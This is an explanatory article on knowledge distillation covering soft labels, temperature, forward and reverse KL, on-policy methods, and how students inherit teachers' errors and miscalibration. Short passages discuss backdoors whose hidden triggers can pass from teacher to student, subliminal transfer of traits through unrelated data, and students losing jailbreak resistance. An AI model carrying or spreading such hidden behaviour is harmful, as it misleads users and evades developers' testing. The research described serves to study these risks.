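# What soft labels and teacher logits pass on in distillation besides the intended task

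## Distillation, logits, soft labels and hard labels

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers usually use it to pass much of the skill of a large, expensive model to a smaller one that costs less to run. They also use it to merge several specialised models into one. A student that learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs on some task can also pick up the teacher's degree of confidence, its systematic errors, records the teacher had memorised in training, and behavioural tendencies with no obvious link to the training data. How much the student picks up depends in part on what the developer gives it to imitate, from a single answer to a complete list of probabilities.

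### From logits to probabilities

A classifier or language model ends in a layer that calculates one raw score, a logit, for each possible answer. For an image classifier the answers are classes. For a language model they are tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary, and the model makes a fresh prediction at every position in a text. A function called the softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. If the teacher's logits are $v_1, \dots, v_N$, its probability for answer $i$ is

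$$p_i = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the logits 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 0 for "car". At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01 (the rounding makes them add up to slightly more than one). At temperature 4 they are 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. The ranking stays the same, but the differences among the unlikely answers now show up in numbers large enough to matter in training.

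A hard label is a single answer used as the training target, such as "dog". A soft label is the teacher's set of probabilities over all the answers, or over its top few. The soft label adds the information in the probabilities of answers the teacher does not choose, which Geoffrey Hinton calls dark knowledge.

### The distillation loss and its origin

The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) credits Hinton's group with the term "distillation", but lists the "model compression" of Bucilă and colleagues (2006) and the "mimicking models" of Ba and Caruana (2014) among the forerunners of the practice. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean started from the problem that a good digit classifier is nearly certain of almost every answer. For one image of a 2, it may give "3" a probability of one in a million and "7" one in a billion, and for another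 image of a 2 the reverse. These ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but the probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect the training loss. Caruana's group had avoided this problem by matching logits directly. Hinton and colleagues instead raised the temperature of both networks during training, then set the student's back to 1 afterwards.

Their loss has two parts. In a common modern form, with $q$ for the student's probabilities and $y$ for the true label, it is

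$$L = \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\right) + (1-\lambda)\left(-\log q_y^{(1)}\right)$$

The superscripts give the temperature, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The second part is ordinary cross-entropy on the true label. Hinton and colleagues wrote the first part as a cross-entropy too, but the two versions differ only by a term that depends on the teacher alone, so they train the student identically. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels. Recent work often keeps the same structure. For example, *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of hidden triggers in distilled language models, weights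 the two parts equally and uses a temperature of 2.

The factor $T^2$ follows from the gradient. With respect to a student logit $z_i$, the gradient of the soft part before rescaling is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. When $T$ is large compared with the logits, and both sets of logits average zero, this is approximately $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$. The gradient therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, and multiplying by $T^2$ keeps the soft part's influence steady when the temperature changes. The same approximation shows that distillation at high temperature amounts to Caruana's logit matching. At lower temperatures, the student can largely ignore the teacher's very negative logits, which may be mostly noise. This helped very small students. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, while with 300 or more, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results.

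Those figures come from experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network, trained on all 60,000 training images with heavy regularisation and small random shifts of the images, made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained without regularisation or shifts made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at temperature 20, it made 74 errors, although its own training images were not shifted.

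Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes, so it recognised about 87% of them without having trained on any images of threes. Its only information about threes was the probability the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. Most of the errors occurred because training had left the constant that the network adds to its logit for "3" much too low. Raising that constant by 3.5 cut the errors on threes to 14, a success rate of 98.6%. The researchers chose 3.5 because it gave the best test performance, which somewhat inflates the 98.6% figure but doesn't affect the 87%. When the student's training images included only 7s and 8s, it misclassified 47.3% of the test set, which fell to 13.2% after a similar correction.

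### What the student receives

A language-model teacher can pass on its predictions in several forms. The table shows each form for the example above, treating the three answers as if they were tokens.

| Signal, from least to most informative | What the student receives |
|---|---|
| Top choice | "dog", every time |
| Sampled text | one token per draw: "dog" about 88 times in 100, "wolf" about 12, "car" less than once |
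| Top-K probabilities (here K = 2) | 0.88 for "dog", 0.12 for "wolf", nothing for "car" |
| Full distribution | 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01 |

The teacher's top choices and its sampled text are both hard labels. A top choice discards the teacher's uncertainty, while samples preserve it on average. A student trained on endless draws from the same context would arrive at the teacher's own probabilities, but long contexts almost never recur, so at most positions in a text the student gets a single draw. Training on sampled text is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which minimises $-\log q(y \mid x)$ for a teacher's response $y$ to a prompt $x$. With soft labels, the student is instead trained to match the teacher's distribution at every position, and the loss is the average of the per-token divergences, as *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) sets out.

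Top-K labels exist mainly because full distributions take so much storage. The largest Gemma 3 model, from Google DeepMind, was trained on 14 trillion tokens with a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, so storing every teacher logit would take about $3.7 \times 10^{18}$ numbers. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) cites this overhead as its reason for keeping only the K largest logits. The student's logits don't need to be stored, because the training program uses them as soon as it computes them.

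Truncation has its own drawback, because the student never learns how much probability the teacher gave to the tokens below the cutoff. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) notes that top-K training tends to produce over-confident students. It instead samples about 12 tokens per position according to the teacher's probabilities, so unlikely tokens are sometimes included. Setting K = 1 nearly brings back the hard label. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, point out that their top-K loss then becomes cross-entropy on the teacher's most probable token, weighted by the teacher's probability for it.

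Probabilities are also harder to transfer between models than text, because the teacher and student must divide text into the same tokens. Even closely related models can have different vocabularies. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 teacher in *Inherited or Learned?* has 64 more output slots than its 1-billion-parameter student, so the experimenters rescaled the teacher's distribution to cover only the shared vocabulary.

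### Whose text, and which direction of KL

So far the student has trained on a fixed body of text, often written by the teacher. This is off-policy distillation. Its weakness is that a deployed student continues from its own earlier tokens, mistakes included, and the training text contains few such situations. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher scores its tokens:

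$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot\mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\!\left(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text the student has generated before position $t$. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) helped establish the method. In one of its tests, the teacher and student were both FLAN-T5 Large, a small model, but the teacher had extra training on school mathematics problems. The teacher solved 20.5% of the test problems, and the student solved 14.4% before distillation. The distilled students surpassed the teacher, and those trained on their own text did best.

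This formula uses reverse KL, whereas Hinton's loss uses forward KL. Forward KL, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, weights each answer by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises a student for giving little probability to any answer the teacher rates as likely. Reverse KL, $\sum_i q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$, weights by the student's probability and penalises answers that the student rates as likely and the teacher does not. For example, a teacher might give three answers probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, while one student concentrates on the first answer (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) and another spreads its probability evenly. Forward KL is lower for the even student (0.32 against 1.24), and reverse KL is lower for the concentrated one (0.58 against 0.68). A student too small to copy its teacher exactly will therefore depart from it in different ways under the two losses.

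Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, calls reverse KL the principled default for on-policy work because it averages over the student's own distribution, which is where the student's samples come from. But pairing reverse KL with on-policy data is only a convention. Tang and colleagues use forward KL on student-written text in their top-K experiments, and many recipes combine both directions. In a typical example, *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) uses forward KL plus cross-entropy on 20,000 teacher-written solutions, then reverse KL on the student's own answers to 50,000 further prompts.

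On-policy scoring varies in how much information the teacher supplies at each position. The teacher may give its whole distribution, its probabilities for the student's top K tokens, as in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), or only its probability for the token the student wrote. In that last case the training signal is a single number, $\log p(y_t) - \log q(y_t)$, with both probabilities conditional on the text so far. It is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student did. As Zhang observes, a negative value lowers the token's probability without indicating what should take its place.

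### What developers use now

The developers of several leading open-weight models train them on a teacher's probabilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that every model in the family was trained with distillation. For each token of pre-training text, the developers sampled 256 logits according to the teacher's probabilities, set the probabilities of all the others to zero and rescaled those that remained. In post-training, the models learned again from a large instruction-tuned teacher. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says only that both stages were similar to Gemma 3's, so the developers probably used the same kind of signal, but the report does not confirm this.

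Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using distillation only for the smaller models. These train first on responses written by the teacher, then on-policy, learning to match the teacher's logits on responses they generate themselves. This gave better results than the four-stage training used for the flagship models and took a tenth of the GPU hours.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first trains separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding. It then merges more than ten of them into one student by minimising a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences on the student's own text. Its engineers rejected the single-token score because it produced noisy gradients and often made training unstable, so they compute the divergence over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. To avoid storing that many logits for every teacher, they keep only the internal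 vector from each teacher's last layer and recompute the logits as needed. Zhang counts the developers of MiMo and GLM-5 among the other users of on-policy distillation.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher can compute its full distribution, but many closed models are available only through an API that does not expose logits (*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, 2026), which leaves outsiders with only sampled text. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes reasoning traces from frontier models as routine training data for smaller open ones. Some researchers use only text even when the weights are public. For example, *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) treats DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 as black boxes and uses only the text of their solutions. Evidence about soft labels therefore applies most directly to work inside laboratories and to users of open weights, while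 evidence about sampled text is more relevant to nearly everyone else.

### Three kinds of inheritance

Some of what a student inherits is visible on ordinary task inputs. A developer can run both models on held-out examples and measure fidelity, which is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's and is distinct from accuracy, or how often the student is right. The developer can use the same examples to measure each model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy, and to check whether the two models make the same mistakes.

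Other inherited behaviour appears only on inputs that were absent from the student's training. The MNIST student's recognition of threes is a useful example. A backdoor, in which a trigger phrase sets off a hidden behaviour, would be harmful, and an ordinary test is unlikely to contain the trigger. Good agreement between teacher and student on task inputs is weak evidence about such behaviour, since two models can match on those inputs and differ on others.

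A student may also pick up a trait, meaning a measurable behavioural tendency other than the skill being distilled, from data with no visible connection to that trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example, in which a teacher with an induced preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on them comes to prefer owls too. One proposed way the trait could pass to the student is through divergence tokens, which are positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens.

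Whether training data is unconnected to a teacher's trait depends on the training signal. Tang and colleagues start their students from a base model, which is pretrained but not fine-tuned, and have them continue ordinary documents while a teacher with an animal preference scores every token. They screen the documents and continuations for words associated with the animal. A person reading the training text would find no trace of it, but the teacher's full distribution includes a probability for the animal's name at every position.

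## What a soft label tells the student about the teacher

When a teacher gives "wolf" a probability of 0.12, part of that number may reflect the photograph, which could show a wolf. The rest reflects the teacher, which may have seen too few wolves in training or may tend to confuse wolves with another animal. The training loss doesn't separate these parts, so a student that matches the number learns both.

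### Lower variance and the teacher's errors

The usual statistical explanation of why soft labels help comes from Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, and a recent survey, *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), repeats it. Let $p^*_y(x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ has label $y$, and let $\ell_y(x)$ be the student's loss on $x$ if the label is $y$. Training should minimise the expected loss on new data:

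$$R = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y p^*_y(x)\,\ell_y(x)\Big]$$

A training set of $N$ hard-labelled examples supplies only one label $y_n$ for each input $x_n$. An ideal teacher, which knew the true probabilities, would supply the whole inner sum. The two resulting estimates of $R$ are

$$\hat R_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \ell_{y_n}(x_n), \qquad \hat R_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \sum_y p^*_y(x_n)\,\ell_y(x_n)$$

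Both are correct on average, but the hard-label estimate also depends on which label each input happened to receive. By the law of total variance, the extra variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_{\text{hard}}) - \mathrm{Var}(\hat R_{\text{soft}}) = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\mid x}\,\ell_y(x)\big]$$

which is never negative. Suppose that photographs of a certain kind show a dog 88% of the time and a wolf 12% of the time, and that the student gives these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. With hard labels, its loss is 0.36 whenever the label is "dog" and 1.20 whenever it is "wolf". With the true probabilities as a soft label, its loss is 0.46 every time, which is the average of the hard-label losses.

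A real teacher's probabilities $p$ only approximate $p^*$. For a bounded loss, and with separate training data for teacher and student, Menon and colleagues showed that the estimate $\hat R_p$ from such a teacher satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R_p - R)^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_y p_y(x)\,\ell_y(x)\Big] + C\,\big(\mathbb{E}_x\|p(x)-p^*(x)\|_2\big)^2$$

where $C$ is a constant. The first term is variance, and it shrinks as the student's training set grows. The second is the squared bias that the teacher's errors introduce, and no amount of extra student data reduces it.

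On this account, the best teacher is the one with the most accurate probabilities, which need not be the one that answers correctly most often. Menon and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using teachers of 8 to 56 layers and an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers answered correctly more often, but their probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

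The bound also suggests that soft labels should help most when the student has little data. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set, a student trained on true labels reached 35% accuracy and a distilled one about 61%. With the whole set, distillation added only 2 points to an accuracy of 74%. When the student had more data than the teacher, true labels eventually outperformed distillation, as expected if the teacher's bias remains after the variance has shrunk.

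But lower variance cannot be the whole explanation. Lanzillotta and colleagues' teacher had trained on the full dataset, so its soft labels carried information from images the student never saw. Most CIFAR photographs also have only one reasonable label, and where the label is certain, the variance reduction above is zero. Menon and colleagues derive a bound on the student's error that tightens as the variance falls, but they acknowledge their bounds may be loose. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that the account leaves the student's gain in accuracy unexplained.

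### Example weighting and class similarity

At temperature 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit for answer $i$ is $q_i - p_i$, the student's probability minus the teacher's. For the correct class $c$, a hard label gives $q_c - 1$ and a soft label gives $q_c - p_c$. A lower teacher probability for the correct class therefore weakens the push towards it, so examples that are difficult for the teacher count for less. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) compares this effect to weighting each example. The comparison is loose, because a weighted hard label keeps pushing $q_c$ towards 1, while a soft label stops pushing once $q_c$ reaches $p_c$.

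A hard label gives each incorrect class a gradient of $q_i$, which pushes its probability towards zero. A soft label pushes the probability of "wolf" down only to 0.12 and that of "car" to less than 0.01. The difference between these two probabilities carries the teacher's dark knowledge about which classes resemble one another.

Furlanello and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by distilling image classifiers of four sizes into students with the same architecture as their teachers. On CIFAR-100, ordinary soft labels reduced the error rate by an average of 0.99 percentage points relative to the teachers. The average gain fell to 0.38 points after they shuffled the probabilities of all the classes except the teacher's top choice, so that "car" might receive the probability meant for "wolf". When they used only the true labels, with each example weighted by the teacher's top probability,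 the gain was 0.11 points, and the largest student did worse than its teacher.

These averages suggest that about three-fifths of the gain depended on which wrong classes received the probability, and that simple weighting contributed little. But the evidence is thin. The results have no error bars, and when Furlanello and colleagues distilled the smallest teacher again with a different random seed, the student's error was 0.66 points higher, which is more than the average gain that remained after the shuffling.

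A shuffled label is still soft, so some of the remaining gain may come from softness alone. Label smoothing tests this without a teacher by replacing a hard label with one that gives the correct class slightly less than 1 and divides the remainder equally among all the classes. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that it raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by only about half a point at every dataset size, and they reject it as an explanation of distillation. They also found that replacing the teacher's soft labels with its top choices reduced the gain from distillation, especially when data was scarce.

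Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found the opposite in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, a study of more than 4,000 trained models. As a control, they replaced the teacher's distribution with equal probabilities for every class while keeping the true labels in the loss, which amounts to label smoothing. For one group of students on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the best version of this control reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the best version of real distillation.

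Different methods may explain some of the disagreement. Mason-Williams and colleagues used full datasets and a temperature of 1, while Lanzillotta and colleagues tuned the temperature for each dataset. At a temperature of 1, a teacher that has fitted its training images almost perfectly produces nearly hard labels. But the TinyImageNet teacher in the example above was right on only 84% of its training images, so its labels were far from hard, and the control still did better. The teacher's information clearly matters when data is scarce, but when data is plentiful, a gain in accuracy is poor evidence that the student learned anything specific to its teacher.

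### Accurate teachers that teach less

Training a teacher with label smoothing can make its student worse, even when it improves the teacher. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) compared two digit classifiers as teachers. The first was trained with hard labels and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. The second was trained with label smoothing instead of dropout. Its error was lower, at 0.59%, but its student's was higher, at 0.91%.

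Müller and colleagues explain this as a loss of information. With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the target for every wrong class is $\alpha/K$. A teacher that fits these targets exactly gives "3" and "7" the same probability on every image of a 2, so its soft label contains nothing that the hard label lacks. To measure the loss, they estimated how much information the difference between two of the teacher's logits carried about which training image it had received. For images from two classes, the estimate fell during training. It fell furthest under label smoothing, to just above the level at which the logits carry information only about the class.

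The second teacher in the digit experiment also lacked dropout, so the experiment changed two things at once. Müller and colleagues had better evidence from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Students of label-smoothed teachers did no better there than students trained with label smoothing and no teacher, and sometimes did worse. This result also complicates the statistical account. Menon and colleagues suggest calibration as one way to judge a teacher's probabilities, but label smoothing generally improved calibration in Müller and colleagues' tests. A standard calibration measure uses only the probability of the top choice, so it can improve even as the differences among the other classes disappear.

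Later work disputed how general the effect is. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports that smoothing and distillation were compatible in image classification and machine translation, except when there were many classes or when some classes were much rarer than others. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) attempts to reconcile the two sets of findings.

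### How closely students copy

A student can benefit from soft labels without reproducing them. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity as the share of test images on which the teacher and student had the same top prediction. They first distilled a small digit classifier into an identical network, using up to several hundred thousand images. The top predictions matched on more than 99% of test images.

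Copying was much less successful on CIFAR-100. A 56-layer student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on fewer than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the training data. When the teacher was instead an ensemble of five networks, the best of many training recipes raised agreement to 86%. These figures overstate how much the students learned from their teachers, because two accurate classifiers will agree on many images just because both are right. Stanton and colleagues also distilled students from an unrelated teacher, and these often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. They found low fidelity on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and in classifying the sentiment of film reviews too.

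Stanton and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to matching the teacher was optimisation, meaning that training settled on a solution different from the teacher's. Limited capacity can't explain the gap, since a student with the teacher's architecture could in principle match it exactly. A shortage of training data doesn't explain it either, because students often failed to match the teacher even on the images used for distillation. With a 20-layer network, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000.

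To test this, they started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights, the student still disagreed substantially with the teacher after training. With 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training made almost no difference. Agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a random start.

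Students that copied their teacher more closely were sometimes less accurate. When teacher and student had the same architecture, the student could be more accurate than the teacher, which is possible only if it fails to copy some of the teacher's answers. As its fidelity to the teacher rose, its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. When the teacher was a more accurate ensemble, higher fidelity usually went with higher accuracy.

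More recent work revises part of this account. Across different dataset sizes, Lanzillotta and colleagues found a strong correlation between the gains in fidelity and accuracy from distillation, although fidelity never reached 100%. In particle physics, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared distilled students with identical networks trained without a teacher. Distillation reduced the KL divergence from the teacher in all 30 teacher–student pairs, by more than half on average. For language models, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites earlier findings that an accurate student may still often disagree with its teacher. Incomplete copying therefore still seems normal, but the amount copied varies greatly with the task and the data.

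### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Mason-Williams and colleagues also examined which of the teacher's answers students copied. Their students had the teacher's architecture and initial weights. One set of controls started the same way but trained without a teacher, on the same data in a different order. The researchers measured each student's agreement with the teacher separately on inputs the teacher got right and inputs it got wrong, and compared both figures with the best control. When a student had copied a substantial amount, agreement usually rose more on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers.

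On TinyImageNet, a teacher that had learned its training set nearly perfectly passed almost nothing to its student. The student disagreed with the teacher on 15.1% of test images, compared with 15.3% for a control. A second teacher, trained on randomly altered images, was more accurate on the test set but fitted its training data less closely, and it passed on far more of its behaviour. Disagreement fell from 19.6% for the control to 13.6% for the student. Agreement on the teacher's mistakes rose by about 12 points. Because this teacher was wrong on 36% of test images, that rise accounts for about 4 of the 6 points of extra agreement.

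The imbalance arises partly because a control usually already agrees with the teacher when the teacher is right, so agreement has little room to rise. The TinyImageNet students were also about as accurate as the control trained without a teacher (64.2% against 64.0%), so they made about as many mistakes, but more of them were the same mistakes the teacher made. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss this change.

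Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced copying. But in the loss they give, the teacher's term lacks the usual $T^2$ factor, so raising the temperature also weakens the teacher's influence. Their results may therefore be weak evidence about the effect of temperature in the standard method.

In the jet-tagging study, distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. But where a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes. This is unsurprising, because if the teacher gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9, the loss pushes the student towards 0.9 just as it would for a right answer. Including true labels in the loss can counteract this, but only where the developer has them.

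### Distillation as a lossy projection

Fidelity on ordinary test inputs is also only one way in which two models can match. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, makes this point about distillation in general. Let $\Phi(M,x)$ be a list of everything one might measure about model $M$ on input $x$, such as its answer, its confidence, the evidence it cites or its willingness to refuse. Training and evaluation use only some of these measurements, which Wang writes as a projection $P_A$. If $T$ is the teacher and $S$ the student, successful distillation brings $P_A\Phi(S,x)$ close to $P_A\Phi(T,x)$ on the inputs used for training. It does not follow that $\Phi(S,x) \approx \Phi(T,x)$, or that the match extends to other kinds of input. For each property $c$ that matters, Wang proposes measuring the remaining difference on inputs chosen to test it:

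$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_c}\big[d_c(\phi_c(T,x),\,\phi_c(S,x))\big]$$

Here $\phi_c$ is a measurement of the property, $D_c$ is the set of test inputs, and $d_c$ measures the difference between the two results. For refusals, $D_c$ might contain requests close to the line between safe and unsafe.

The argument's logic is almost trivial, and its strength depends on whether such differences occur in practice. Wang collects evidence from earlier research under nine headings.

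| Kind of loss | What a good score may still show | What the student may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive distribution | The top answer | Probabilities of other answers, the shape of the teacher's uncertainty |
| Representations and relations | Similar outputs | Internal features, attention patterns, invariances |
| Capability boundary | Average accuracy | Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, reliability for particular groups |
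| Privacy and memorisation | Usefulness on the task | Protection against leaks of training records |
| Calibration and abstention | Correct answers when a test demands an answer | Reliable confidence, knowing when not to answer |
| Process and on-policy stability | The final answer | Self-checking, recovery from its own errors, faithful reasoning traces |
| Grounding and provenance | Factual-looking text | Good choice of evidence, accurate citations |
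| Safety boundary | The style of refusals, an overall safety score | Resistance to jailbreaks, the balance between refusing too much and too little |
| Long tail and diversity | Common patterns | Rare cases, minority classes, variety in generated data |

The evidence for these losses varies, and Wang offers the list as a checklist and does not claim that every loss occurs in every student. In one of the more concrete examples, which concerns models of computer code, students that kept their accuracy on conventional tests suffered performance drops up to 285% greater under adversarial attack, and accuracy tests missed behavioural discrepancies of up to 62%.

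Such losses can arise when the signal omits part of the teacher's distribution or the training inputs cover only some situations. Stanton and colleagues found that optimisation may also fail to make the student match the teacher, even when the student has all the information it needs.

Wang accepts that a student need not preserve everything. If the teacher is overconfident or refuses harmless requests, a student that departs from it may be better. But the distillation loss does not separate the properties a developer wants to keep from those they would rather remove. A student may lose the teacher's caution on unusual requests because the training data contained none, yet keep a mistaken association that affects the teacher's probabilities on ordinary inputs. In experiments with small language models trained on Shakespeare, Mason-Williams and colleagues deliberately gave a teacher a specific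 error, and distillation passed it on to the student.

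## Confidence and calibration

Users can also rely on the probabilities that a student copies from its teacher to judge how far to trust each answer. A company may let a small distilled model answer customers whenever its confidence exceeds 90%, and pass the remaining questions to a larger model or a person. This rule works only if answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, because mistakes made with high confidence go straight to customers.

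Filtering by unreliable confidence can be worse than not filtering. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had GPT-5-nano rate about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of US Federal Reserve meetings for how strongly they favoured tight monetary policy. They estimated how the ratings changed with consumer prices. The slope was 0.0855 with human ratings and 0.0477 with the model's. When they kept only sentences the model rated with over 90% reported confidence, the slope fell to 0.0261, even further from the human figure.

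### Measuring calibration

The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, finds the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the differences:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a teacher is 95% confident in every answer but right 80% of the time, so its ECE is 15 points. A student that copies this confidence but is right only 70% of the time has an ECE of 25 points. Its calibration is worse than the teacher's because it is less accurate at the same confidence.

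A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence. If the same student reported 70% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell which answers to check. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they applied standard corrections to GPT-5-nano's stated confidence. Several corrections cut its ECE from 40 points to between 2 and 3, but tended to squeeze the scores into a narrow range around the model's average accuracy. Researchers therefore also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), and measures of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

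Whether a student counts as well calibrated also depends on what its probabilities are compared with. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a student's probabilities agree with its teacher's, and treats ECE on true labels as less relevant to distillation. But ECE on true labels matters more to anyone who relies on the student's answers, because a perfect copy of an overconfident teacher would do well on SMECE despite being poorly calibrated against the true labels.

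### How overconfidence enters the soft label

Many teachers are overconfident because they trained on hard labels. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so training can keep raising the logit of the correct class long after the classifier gets the example right. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, model the result as a mixture of a calibrated distribution $p^{\text{cal}}$ and the hard label $y$, with $k$ as the degree of overconfidence:

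$$p = (1-k)\,p^{\text{cal}} + k\,y$$

Putting this into the usual distillation loss, and leaving out the temperature and a constant, gives

$$L = -(1-\lambda+\lambda k)\log q_y \;-\; \lambda(1-k)\sum_i p_i^{\text{cal}}\log q_i$$

Overconfidence moves weight from the soft label to the hard one. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ was 0.9, which nominally gives the hard label a weight of 0.1, but with $k = 0.5$ its effective weight would be 0.55. This analysis applies when the teacher is overconfident in the correct answer, as it usually is on its own training data. When the teacher is confidently wrong, the extra weight goes to the wrong answer.

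The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single constant. The constant is normally chosen to make the true labels of held-out examples as probable as possible. For the dog photograph, a constant of 1.5 lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.88 to 0.77 and raises the probability of "wolf" from 0.12 to 0.20. The top choice doesn't change, so the teacher's accuracy stays the same.

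A calibration temperature applies only to the teacher, whereas the temperature in Hinton's loss applies to both teacher and student and so doesn't correct the teacher's overconfidence. A student that matches its teacher perfectly at temperature 4 also matches it at temperature 1, including its overconfidence.

However, temperature scaling uses the same constant for every input. If a teacher is 99% sure of an easy photograph and 99% sure of a mistake, temperature scaling can't lower its confidence in the mistake alone. It also can't restore information about similar classes that the teacher's training erased. Choosing the constant from hard labels causes another problem when people disagree about the right label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) measures this problem by comparing the Brier score at the temperature fitted to hard labels with the score at the best possible temperature,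 both computed against the distribution of human labels.

### Teacher calibration and student accuracy

Kim, Park and colleagues distilled 17 teachers into each of two small students on CIFAR-100. They measured the teachers' calibration with adaptive calibration error, a variant of expected calibration error that covers every class and puts equal numbers of examples in each bin. The teachers' calibration error accounted for 92% of the variation in one student's accuracy and 90% in the other's, while the teachers' accuracy accounted for 68% and 56%. The teachers also differed in architecture, so the correlation doesn't establish that calibration was the cause.

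The researchers then softened each teacher with a constant of 1.5 and repeated the distillation. Under the standard loss, accuracy rose by 0.13 to 2.17 percentage points in 10 of 11 CIFAR-100 pairs and fell by 0.16 points in the other. On ImageNet, a small student had reached 68.6% with ordinary distillation from a 50-layer teacher, compared with 68.9% when trained without a teacher. With the softened teacher, it reached 71.6%.

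They measured the calibration of both models in two pairs. The table gives only the overconfident part of ECE, in percentage points.

| Teacher → student | Teacher | Its student | Softened teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 → ShuffleNetV1 | 9.3 | 16.9 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | 11.2 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

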